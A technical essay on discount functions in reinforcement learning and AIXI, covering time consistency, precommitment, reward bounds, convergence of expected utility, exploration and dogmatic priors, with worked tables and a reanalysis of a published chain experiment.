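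$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k,\qquad \alpha_k>0$$

The multiple α_k may differ from one step to the next, but at any one step it must be the same for all future rewards.

This condition is enough. At step *k* the agent compares policies by their weighted sums of future rewards. If every weight is α_k times the original, every policy's sum is also multiplied by α_k. Since α_k is positive, this doesn't change which policy has the highest sum. The rewards before step *k* are the same for every policy still open to the agent, so they don't affect the comparison either.

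The condition is also necessary, because for any mismatch between the lists there is an offer that makes the agent change its mind. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives step 20 half the weight of step 10, but at step 5 it gives step 20 70% of the weight of step 10. The agent can have a reward of either 0.6 at step 10 or 1 at step 20. At step 1 it prefers the 0.6, but at step 5 it prefers to wait for the 1. Lattimore and Hutter's proof constructs the offer in the same way, with an early reward halfway between the two ratios.

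An agent that uses the same list of weights throughout its life satisfies the condition with α_k = 1. The list can have almost any shape, so power discounting and a fixed lifetime are both consistent.

### Weights that move with the agent

The choice of weights is much narrower if a reward *n* steps away always gets the same weight *w_n*, whatever the current step. The reward at step *t* is *t* − 1 steps away at step 1 and *t* − 2 steps away at step 2. The theorem then requires *w_*(*t*−2) to be α_2 times *w_*(*t*−1) for every *t* from 2 onwards, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before it. This is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α_2.

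Strotz had proved this in continuous time for a person using up a fixed stock of goods. He explains it with a person who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. With geometric discounting, the person gives the two years the same relative weight in 1957 as in 1956, and so has no reason to revise the division.

With other weights, such as power discounting with an exponent of 2, sliding can make the agent abandon its plan. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 0.5 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. If the weights belong to the steps, a reward at step 11 always counts for (10/11)², or about 0.83, times as much as one at step 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 1 and does. If the weights slide, the ratio at step 1 is also 0.83, and the agent makes the same plan. But when it reaches step 10, the two rewards have weights of 1 and 1/4, so it takes the 0.5. People often reverse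 their preferences in this way. Economists commonly model this with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *n* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κ*n*) for some constant κ.

Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if the agent counts *n* from the start of the task instead of from the present step. Its policy must then depend on how much time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* compares such an agent with one that applies the same rule at every step. The consistent agent reached high returns faster and outperformed the other.

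Changing γ over time also causes inconsistency. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount their whole future geometrically but use a different γ at each step. If γ is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 2, the agent changes its mind about how much step 4 matters relative to step 3. Power discounting avoids this problem because at step 1 the agent already gives steps 1,000 and 1,001 the same relative weights it will use when it reaches them.

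### Always looking two steps ahead

Lattimore and Hutter use a version of the waiting problem to show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step the agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or stop. Stopping at step *k* gives a reward of *k*/(*k* + 1) at that step and nothing afterwards, so the rewards for stopping at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

One agent always counts the rewards of the present step and the next one equally and ignores later ones. Another uses geometric discounting with γ = 0.9. The geometric values in the table give the present step full weight, so stopping at step *k* is worth 0.9^(*k*−1) × *k*/(*k* + 1) when valued from the start.

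| Step | Reward for stopping now | Reward for stopping one step later | Geometric value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 0.583 |

At step 1, the two-step agent plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At step 2 it can see the 3/4, so it plans to wait once more. It does the same at every step and gets nothing. This agent has a best plan at every step but never carries it out, whereas in the undiscounted endless version no best plan exists. Looking further ahead doesn't help if the horizon moves forward with the agent. An agent that always looks a thousand steps ahead always plans to stop at the last step it can see, which is one step later each time.

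The geometric agent plans to stop at step 3. When it gets there, it compares 0.75 for stopping now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting one more step, so it stops. It would do the same even if it could see only two steps ahead, as long as it discounted the next step by a factor of 0.9.

Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, so the limit of their planning also moves forward with each turn. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems in practice, presumably because few strategic games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

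### AIXI with a fixed and a moving horizon

In AIXI's equation, the last step *m* is fixed. An agent with a lifetime of 100 steps adds up 100 rewards at step 1 and only 11 at step 90, but it never changes the weight of any particular reward, so it is consistent. An agent that always adds up the next 100 rewards is inconsistent, because the reward at step 101 has a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and multiplying the weights by a positive number can't turn 0 into 1. People use the phrase "finite horizon" for both agents, so it is easy to attribute the second agent's inconsistency to the first.

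The question came up on the forum LessWrong after Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed giving AIXI a utility function instead of rewards. A commenter objected that AIXI was already inconsistent. Its limit, written *m_k*, can depend on the present step *k*. At step *k* the agent plans as if it will keep *m_k*, but at the next step it uses *m*_(*k*+1). Replies noted that AIXI's horizon is configurable and recommended *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the work that contains the theorem.

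The commenter's objection applies to an AIXI whose limit moves, but not to one with a fixed lifetime or with a fixed weight for each time step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses weights of this kind, so the reward at step *k* has weight γ_k whatever the present step.

Power discounting and a limit that moves with age both make the agent look further ahead as it gets older, but they can lead to different choices. If an agent adds up all rewards until it is twice its present age, it waits forever once the offers of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on begin. If an agent using power discounting with an exponent of 2 receives the first offer at age 100, it plans to wait for 7/8 and takes it when the time comes.

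The commenter also suggested that a moving limit might matter little if the near future is a good guide to the whole. Lattimore and Hutter prove something similar for weights that are nearly consistent. They add up the differences between each list of weights and the next. Judged by its first list, the agent loses no more than this sum by changing its mind, apart from an arbitrarily small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in the weights are therefore harmless. For an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only 50 steps ahead, the bound is less than 0.06, out of a possible total of almost 10. The two-step agent's equal weights change by 1 at every step, so the bound places no useful limit on its loss. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the loss comes very close to the bound.

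### An agent that expects to change its mind

An agent that knows its weights will change can try to bind itself. Strotz calls this precommitment and opens his article with Odysseus, who asks to be tied up so that he cannot act on his later wishes. His own example is taking an academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, even though he could have used the interest. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, before the evening's temptation.

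To precommit, an agent must remove some of its later options, which is a disadvantage when the future is uncertain. Strotz thinks this is why people don't precommit more often, since they also pay to keep their options open. An agent that can't precommit can still predict what it will do later and choose the best plan that it will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses one action and judges the entire future by its own weights. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing later, or take 1 at step 1 and then choose either 3 at step 2 or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Some of these rewards are greater than 1, but dividing them all by 4 would not change the agent's choices. At step 1, the agent gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and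 2. At step 2, it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value of what remains at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind passes up the 4, expecting a value of 9. At step 2 it takes the 3 and ends up with a value of 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 and gets a value of 8. If it could commit itself to the last row, it would get 9, so at step 1 it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to do so.

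The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player can gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened so far. When the game has a last step, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards. An endless life has no last step, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists under the same conditions that guarantee a best policy for each list of weights. They ignore all rewards after step *n*, solve the shorter game, and let *n* grow. Some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium policy for the endless game.

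Following an equilibrium can help the agent that always looks two steps ahead. In one equilibrium, it stops at every odd step and waits at every even one. It then takes the 1/2 at step 1, because it knows that it would wait at step 2 and it does not look as far as step 3. In the only other equilibrium, it stops at even steps and waits at odd ones, and gets 2/3. The player at step 1 moves first and prefers the 2/3, but Lattimore and Hutter have no general rule for choosing between equilibria, and they count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

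Consistent planning can also produce behaviour that no single list of weights explains. If the tempting 3 in the example is changed to 1, the player at step 2 waits for the final 3, so the player at step 1 can safely pass up the 4. The agent now chooses 1, 1, 3 when 4, 0, 0 is available, although in the original version it chose 4, 0, 0 when 1, 1, 3 was available. An agent with one fixed list of weights could do both only if it valued the two sequences equally.

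A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed a similar design for an agent whose utility function changes. The agent judges outcomes by its present utility function but predicts its later choices using the utility functions it will have then. More recent work looks for ways to compute such equilibria. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) covers problems with no final step, where the inconsistency may come from sources other than discounting, such as a preference that trades average reward against its variance. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) presents a method intended to learn the equilibrium by trial and error, and notes that almost all reinforcement learning methods in continuous time assume consistent preferences.

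### Two consistent goals that add up to endless delay

An agent can also be inconsistent when each of its goals is consistent on its own. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3. It discounts play with γ = 0.5 and work with γ = 0.9, and adds the two discounted sums.

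| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

Playing today instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Playing tomorrow gains only 0.25 by today's weights and loses 0.27, so the best plan is to play for exactly one day. The next morning the agent faces the same table and plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans. Each goal has geometric weights, but the sum of two geometric lists with different rates isn't geometric. A simulated agent with sliding hyperbolic weights procrastinates in much the same way.

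Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He requires the combined preferences to follow the usual axioms of expected utility, to be time consistent, and to rank two options equally whenever they are equally good for each goal. If the goals can have different discount rates, no combination that ignores the past meets all these requirements.

The remedy is to let the agent remember how much time has passed for each goal. After one day it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, as the agent expected the day before, so it starts working. The agent needs to store only one extra number per goal. AIXI doesn't need this remedy because it receives a single reward and applies one list of weights to all of it.

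Pitis is not satisfied with full consistency, however, because it lets the agent's first-day preferences govern its behaviour for ever, even if its preferences later change. One compromise is to reset the weights every *N* days, which makes the agent play on one day in every *N*. He prefers historical discounting, in which the influence of earlier preferences fades gradually. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how slowly it fades.

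He tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value play only as an occasional break, once every ten days. With η = 0, past preferences have no influence. The agent plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200, but it never takes the breaks it has come to value. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. This respects its later preferences and is worth 3.198 by the standards of the first day, only 0.002 less than with η = 1.

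## A brief intense reward against a long modest one

A list of weights also determines how much duration an agent will give up for a more intense reward. Suppose the agent makes a single choice and knows exactly what each option brings. Option A gives a reward of 1, the highest possible, for *n* steps and then 0 forever. Option B gives a smaller reward *r* at every step forever.

### The break-even length

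At step *k*, let *W*(*n*) be the share of the remaining weight that falls on the next *n* steps:

$$W(n)=1-\frac{\Gamma_{k+n}}{\Gamma_k}$$

Option A gives a reward of 1 on this share of the weight and 0 on the rest, so its value is *W*(*n*). Option B gives a reward of *r* on all of the weight, so its value is *r*. The agent takes A if *W*(*n*) is greater than *r*, so the break-even length is an effective horizon. To break even, the burst has to cover half of the remaining weight if *r* is 0.5, and 99% if *r* is 0.99.

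With a fixed lifetime of *m* steps, each step carries 1/*m* of the weight at the start. A is worth *n*/*m* and wins if *n* is greater than *r* times *m*. With geometric discounting, *W*(*n*) is 1 − γ^*n*, so A wins if 1 − γ^*n* is greater than *r*. With power discounting and an exponent of 2, the weight from step *k* onwards is about 1/*k*, so *W*(*n*) is about *n*/(*k* + *n*). Solving for *n* gives

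$$n>\frac{\ln(1-r)}{\ln\gamma}\ \text{ (geometric)},\qquad n>\frac{r}{1-r}\,k\ \text{ (power, exponent 2)}$$

The second formula is exact for weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which Hutter calls quadratic discounting. These weights hardly differ from 1/*k*² after the first few steps, and the last two rows of the table use them. Option A is better if the burst is longer than the number shown.

| Discount function | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
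|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 1,000, at step 1 | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10.5 | 69 | 229 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
| Quadratic, at age 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 90 |
| Quadratic, at age 1,000 | 111 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

If the weights have a finite sum, a long enough finite burst of reward 1 is worth more than a reward of *r* for ever, however close *r* is to 1, because the weight that remains after the burst shrinks towards zero as the burst gets longer. An agent with γ = 0.99 will prefer 70 steps of reward 1 followed by zeros for ever to a reward of 0.5 for ever. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would never choose the burst, since any finite burst followed by zeros has an average of 0.

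Age affects the three kinds of agent differently. Offered a burst of 100 steps at the maximum reward or a steady 0.5, an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts the burst at every age, and one with γ = 0.999 always refuses it. An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps refuses until it has fewer than 200 steps left, when the burst comes to more than half of what it could still collect. The agent with quadratic weights accepts the burst before age 100 and refuses it afterwards. Its plans are still consistent over time, so if it knows at age 10 that the offer will come at age 200, it already plans to refuse.

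The exponent of a power discount decides how steeply the price rises with age. By the formula for the effective horizon in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the break-even length is

$$n\approx\Bigl[(1-r)^{-1/(\beta-1)}-1\Bigr]k$$

To beat a steady reward of 0.9, a burst has to last about 2.2 times the agent's age if the exponent is 3, nine times if it is 2, and 99 times if it is 1.5. Hutter's weights of 1/(*k* ln² *k*) shrink more slowly, so the burst has to be much longer. Their remaining sum is roughly 1/ln *k*, which means the burst has to last until about step *k*^10, or step 10^20 for an agent aged 100.

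Few real choices are between the maximum and nothing. If A gives *a* for *n* steps and *b* for ever after, with *b* below *r* and *r* below *a*, it wins when

$$W(n)>\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the burst gives a reward of 1 per step, the steady option gives 0.5, and the reward after the burst is 0.4 instead of 0. The burst then needs to cover only a sixth of the total discount weight to match the steady option. With γ = 0.99, 19 steps are enough instead of 69.

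Discounting also favours intensity over duration when the totals are equal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for 100 steps is worth 0.63, a reward of 0.5 for 200 steps is worth 0.43, and a reward of 0.25 for 400 steps is worth 0.25. All three add up to 100, and an agent with a fixed lifetime of at least 400 steps would be indifferent between them. The discounting agent has no taste for intensity as such. The more intense version simply arrives sooner. (Whether an agent could care about the order or shape of its rewards for their own sake is a separate matter.)

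### When the modest reward starts late

A delay makes B less valuable, because B then pays nothing on the weight of the first *d* steps. A wins if

$$W(n)>r\,\bigl(1-W(d)\bigr)$$

When *r* is 0.5 and the modest stream is delayed by 100 steps, a burst must last more than 450 steps to beat it for an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps. Without the delay, the burst would have to last more than 500. The delay has a much larger effect with γ = 0.99. It reduces the stream's value to 0.18, so 21 steps at the maximum reward beat it, compared with 69 without the delay.

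With quadratic weights, the effect of a delay depends on the agent's age. The condition becomes

$$n>\frac{r\,k^2}{d+(1-r)\,k}$$

At age 10, an agent prefers a single step of reward 1 to a reward of 0.5 per step that starts after a delay of 100 steps and continues for ever. At age 100, the reward of 1 has to last 34 steps to be preferred, about a third of what it would need without the delay. At age 1,000 it has to last 834 steps, against about 1,000 without the delay. The delay makes proportionally less difference to older agents because 100 steps is ten times the age of the youngest agent here but only a tenth of the age of the oldest.

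An agent can prefer a short run of full reward now to an endless run that starts late enough. Let A be a reward of 1 for 69 steps and then 0 for ever, and let B be a reward of 0 for 69 steps and then 1 for ever. An agent with γ = 0.99 values A at 0.5002 and B at 0.4998, so it chooses A. If the endless run starts after 459 steps, the agent prefers even a single immediate reward of 1. An agent with quadratic weights has the same preference at age 100 only if the delay is longer than 10,000 steps, the square of its age.

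### What the bound on rewards does

Every reward in these comparisons lies between 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, a large enough reward on a single step could outweigh a modest reward that lasts forever. With γ = 0.99, the first step carries 1% of the total weight, so a reward of 91 on that step would beat 0.9 on every step. Because rewards are capped at 1, a single step is worth no more than a reward of 0.01 on every step.

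The value of a reward in a single step depends on that step's share of the remaining weight. Hutter divides all the remaining weight by the weight of the present step and calls the result the quasi-horizon. A reward of 1 in the present step, with nothing after it, is worth as much as a steady reward of 1 divided by the quasi-horizon. The quasi-horizon is the number of steps left for an agent with a fixed lifetime, 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting, and *k* + 1 for quadratic weights at step *k*. So the bound on rewards keeps one step from outweighing a long modest reward only if the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.4, the present step has 60% of the weight, and one step at the maximum beats 0.5 forever. With any γ, one step can beat a steady reward that is small enough.

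The limits of the scale need not be 0 and 1. Hutter points out that rewards between any two fixed numbers *a* and *b* can be converted by subtracting *a* and dividing by *b* − *a*. Each value changes in the same way, so the ranking of endless futures stays the same. (Moving the zero point can matter if the agent might die, because death then has to be placed somewhere on the scale.)

A cap on scores changes the ranking, and the designer decides where to put it. Suppose an ordinary good step scores 10 points and the best imaginable one scores 1,000. If the designer divides all scores by 1,000, the ordinary step gets 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 a burst of two best steps beats an endless run of ordinary ones. If the designer instead caps scores at 100 and divides by 100, the ordinary step gets 0.1 and the burst has to last 11 steps. With a cap of 20, it has to last 69. The agent then gets the same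 reward for a score of 20 as for one of 1,000, so no step can be worth more than twice an ordinary good one.

A cap on rewards also limits what an agent can gain once it is doing well. If the cap is 1 and the agent already gets 0.99 at every step, no offer can add more than 0.01 per step. The agent would turn down a gamble with a 98% chance of 1 forever and a 2% chance of 0 forever, because the gamble's expected reward is only 0.98 per step.

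The bound also limits the influence of unlikely worlds. AIXI's prior includes programs that predict enormous rewards on no evidence, and AIXI can't rule out all of them. If such a program has a probability of 2^−50, and no value can exceed 1, it can add at most 2^−50 to the value of any policy. Without the bound, a predicted reward worth 2^60 would add 2^10, or 1,024, and outweigh every ordinary consideration.

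If an agent lives forever, its total reward can be infinite even when each reward is bounded. Bounding the rewards guarantees a finite total only if the rewards are also weighted and the weights have a finite sum.

Several generalisations of AIXI keep utility bounded above and below. Aslanides, in the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), describes agents that replace the reward with a utility function of the history so far, which must be bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* instead requires utility functions to be continuous. When each step has finitely many possible actions and responses, this makes them bounded, because every continuous function on histories then has a maximum and a minimum.

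### Utility without a bound

Without a bound on utility, expected utility can be infinite. In one lottery, world 1 has probability 1/2 and utility 2, world 2 has probability 1/4 and utility 4, world 3 has probability 1/8 and utility 8, and so on. Each world adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. If utility grew more slowly, with world *k* giving a utility of *k*, the expected utility would be only 2.

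Making rewards grow more slowly doesn't help an agent with a prior like AIXI's. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for a single choice. The environment there is an unknown function from numbers to numbers. The agent has tested some inputs, picks a new one, and gets a utility that depends on the output. If a program can compute the utility function, the expected utility of the new input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded. Taking the logarithm of every reward, or the logarithm of the logarithm, makes no difference, because the result still has no upper limit.

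The result extends to an agent that acts again and again, according to de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. This version makes assumptions about both the prior and the utility function:

- Every computable environment has a positive probability. There is also a program that reads the description of an environment and computes a positive number that its probability can't fall below.
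- Utility depends only on the endless sequence of the agent's perceptions.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find proof of this. Given the beginning of some sequences, it computes a level that utility will reach however the sequence continues, and these guaranteed levels exceed every number.

Every computable utility function without an upper limit satisfies the third assumption. Under all three assumptions, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, expected utility is undefined. Either way, the agent cannot rank its policies by expected utility.

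The proof relies on short programs being able to output very large numbers. If we list all programs in order, we can define *B*(*n*) as the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs before it halts. For any computable function *f*, *B*(*n*) is greater than *f*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*.

For each *n*, we can build an environment around the program that holds the record among the first *n*. The environment first reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far. It then runs the program to get the number *B*(*n*), searches for a sequence of perceptions that guarantees at least this much utility, and gives the agent that sequence. An algorithm can build this environment from the program's place in the list, so the lower limit on the environment's probability is a computable function of that place. One divided by this function is also computable, and *B* exceeds it infinitely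 often. Infinitely many of these environments therefore have a utility greater than one divided by their probability. Each of them adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

Experience doesn't help the agent, because these environments are consistent with its whole history and so never lose probability when it updates. Comparing policies by their difference in utility doesn't help either. The enormous terms from these environments cancel, since the environments ignore what the agent does, but the prior also contains environments that give the same enormous rewards only if the agent goes left on its next move, and others that give them only if it goes right. The difference in utility between going left and going right then has infinitely many large terms of both signs.

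Of the four ways De Blanc lists to make expected utility converge, the simplest is a bounded utility function, which AIXI has by construction. Another is to consider fewer environments, but then the model no longer covers every computable world. A third is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded, but a sequence with a utility of a million has no program shorter than a million bits and so gets a tiny probability.

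The last option is to let utility depend on the world itself and not just on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the proof, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. If the assumption is dropped, the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility may still fail to converge. Convergence would depend on the utility function, and de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some functions that depend on the world.

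### A chain of six steps

In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, the agent can take a modest reward of 4 at any step or make six moves along a chain to reach an intense reward of 1,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the modest reward is 0.004.

Over a 200-step run, the chain yields a total reward of 33,000, while the small reward adds up to 792, so only discounting or poor planning could make an agent refuse the chain.

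For geometric discounting, the exact break-even point is easy to find. Seen from the start of the chain, the first large reward has a weight of γ^5 and each later one γ^6 times the weight of the one before. The two policies are equally good if

$$\frac{1000\,\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^6}=\frac{4}{1-\gamma}$$

The solution is a γ of about 0.36. Lamont and colleagues tested γ in steps of 0.1, and the simulated agent switched later than this.

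| γ | Value of always taking 4 | Value of always following the chain | What the simulated agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | took the 4 |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 10.3 | took the 4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 31.7 | switched between the two |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 81.6 | followed the chain |

The agent chose the worse option at 0.4 and wavered at 0.5. Lamont and colleagues attribute the wavering to a small difference in value between the two policies, but the chain is worth about four times as much as the alternative.

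The Monte Carlo search is a more likely cause. Six random moves complete the chain only once in 64 attempts, so the search undervalues the chain until it has concentrated on it. The planner also adds a bonus to actions it has tried less often. It divides its value estimates by 10,000 (the search depth of 10 times the reward range of 1,000), which reduces the difference at γ = 0.4 to about 0.0004. With the settings used, that is about the same as the bonus for an action that has had half of the 10,000 samples. The switch point therefore seems to reflect the planner as well as the discount function.

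With power discounting, the agent took the small reward of 4 for about the first 100 steps. Then it began to alternate, collecting a large reward and going back to the small one for a few steps. It took fewer small rewards each time, until it only followed the chain. Its total was 15,412, from 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. On their conference poster, Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing horizon.

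The printed formula doesn't predict this. The exponent was 1.01, so the weight of step *t* is *t*^(−1.01). At step 1, the first large reward is worth 1,000 × 6^(−1.01), or about 164, while six small rewards are worth about 10. An agent that planned exactly would therefore follow the chain from the beginning. With an exponent of 3, it would take the reward of 4 once and start on the chain at step 2. The exponent would have to be about 100 to keep the agent short-sighted for 100 steps.

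The weights do favour the chain more strongly as the agent ages, from about 17 to 1 at step 1 to about 41 to 1 at step 100. So the horizon does grow, but by this formula the agent is never short-sighted. Something in the search or the code must have produced those 100 steps. Lamont and colleagues had trouble tuning the search for power discounting, and the alternating phase also looks like the result of noisy planning.

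For the hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κ*n*), Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 now and start on the chain at the next step, but then made the same plan again. The researchers compared each action with the plan made one step earlier. All 200 actions broke the plan at κ = 1.8, and none did at any other setting.

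The results for the other settings differ between the two versions of the paper. In the full version, Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was short-sighted for κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above it. In the shorter conference version, they report the reverse, which is what theory predicts, since a smaller κ makes an agent more far-sighted, as Lattimore and Hutter note.

The printed formula gives the chain the higher value throughout the tested range, so neither version follows from it. The first large reward and the six small rewards available in the same time are worth the following amounts.

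| κ | One large reward, on the sixth move | Six small rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 167 | 9.8 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 3.0 | 62.5 | 6.5 |

Starting at once is also better than starting one step later. At κ = 1.8, a one-step delay gains a reward of 4 but reduces the value of the large reward from 100 to about 85.

The formula does predict endless delay for a larger κ. For a planner that looks ten steps ahead, as this one did, compare starting now and taking the 4 in the four steps left over with taking the 4 now, then following the chain, and taking the 4 in the last three steps. The second plan is better if

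$$4>\frac{1000}{1+5\kappa}-\frac{1000}{1+6\kappa}+\frac{4}{1+6\kappa}$$

This holds for κ above about 8.1. The agent never gives up on the chain, because even for a very large κ, one large reward six moves after starting at the next step is worth far more than the small rewards it would replace. So at every step the agent plans to start at the next one, and it collects 4 each time.

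## Giving up reward now in order to learn

The agent in the chain experiment knew its environment, so it only had to decide whether a distant reward was worth six moves. AIXI starts without knowing what its actions do, and it may have to give up reward to find out. It has no separate drive to explore, because the expected sum already includes the rewards it could gain by using what it learns. AIXI tries something unknown only if it expects to gain more over its remaining future than it gives up now.

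### The price of one pull

Suppose an agent has two levers. It knows that the first pays *r* at every step. The second pays either 1 every time, with probability *p*, or 0 every time, and a single pull reveals which. If the agent never tries the second lever, its future is worth *r*. If it tries the lever and the lever is good, it keeps pulling it, for a value of 1. If the lever is bad, it gets nothing at this step and then goes back to the first lever, which with geometric discounting is worth γ*r*. The pull is worth making if

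$$p+(1-p)\,\gamma r>r,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{r(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma r}$$

When *r* is 0.5, *p* has to be above 1/3 if γ is 0.5, but only above about 0.01 if γ is 0.99. An agent that maximized only the next reward would need a *p* above 0.5. The table gives this threshold for several agents.

| Discount function | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
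| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.083 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0089 |
| Lifetime of 1,000, at step 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0089 |
| Lifetime of 1,000, at step 991 | 0.091 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic, at age 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic, at age 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.018 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes less willing to experiment towards the end, when it has little time left to use what it learns. An agent with quadratic weights becomes more willing to experiment as it ages, while the willingness of an agent with geometric discounting does not change with age.

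This permanently limits how much a geometric agent can value learning. Knowledge raises reward only at later steps, and with γ = 0.99 all later steps together have 99 times the weight of the present one. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.005. Pulling the lever lowers expected reward by 0.495 now and raises it by 0.0025 at every later step, so the gains make up for the loss after 198 more steps. The geometric agent values those gains at only 99 × 0.0025, or about 0.25, so it never pulls the lever, whatever its age. If the lever is good, the agent misses out on 0.5 per step forever.

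An agent with quadratic weights eventually pulls the lever. From age 199, pulling at once is better than never pulling, but waiting is better still, because the agent then gives up reward on a step with less weight. The best plan is to pull at about age 400.

A row of levers with unknown payouts is called a bandit. The usual measure of success is regret, the expected total reward that an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the best lever from the start. Lattimore and Hutter cite the result that a Bayesian agent with geometric discounting has linear regret in bandits, meaning that its loss grows in proportion to time, while other algorithms achieve logarithmic regret. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent with a more far-sighted discount function has sublinear regret in bandits and some more general classes of environments, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero. Regret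 counts all steps equally, but the geometric agent gives later rewards less weight, so it is right by its own weights to refuse a pull that gives up reward now in order to learn.

### Choices with no way back

The agent risks little reward by testing the unknown lever because it can return to the old one. Suppose instead that it can't go back after the first pull, and gets either 1 or 0 at every step from then on. Its expected reward per step from pulling the lever is then *p*, so it does so only if *p* is greater than *r*, whatever its discount function. With *r* = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the threshold for *p* rises from about 1% to 50%, because the agent can't act on what it learns.

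In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent's first action leads to either endless reward or none, and the agent has no action it knows to be safe. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives such an environment 99.9% of the weight. Under this prior, every policy has an intelligence score above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that traps of this kind also make sublinear regret impossible in general environments.

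### A prior that forbids experiments

A trap can control an agent's behavior even if it exists only in the agent's prior. Leike and Hutter show that a "dogmatic prior" can keep AIXI following any computable policy, however foolish. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The rest of the weight, set by a small number ε, goes to the ordinary prior.

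With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that any departure from the policy leads to hell. Following the policy never changes this belief, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions as long as the agent follows it. A departure is worth at most 0.0099, since the value under the ordinary prior is at most 1. AIXI therefore stays with the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from it. It could correct its belief only by departing from the policy, which it thinks will almost certainly lead to hell.

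Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. In a bandit, it can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward. In the prediction task, AIXI learns to predict well if its horizon is so short that it counts only the next reward, because later punishment then can't deter it.

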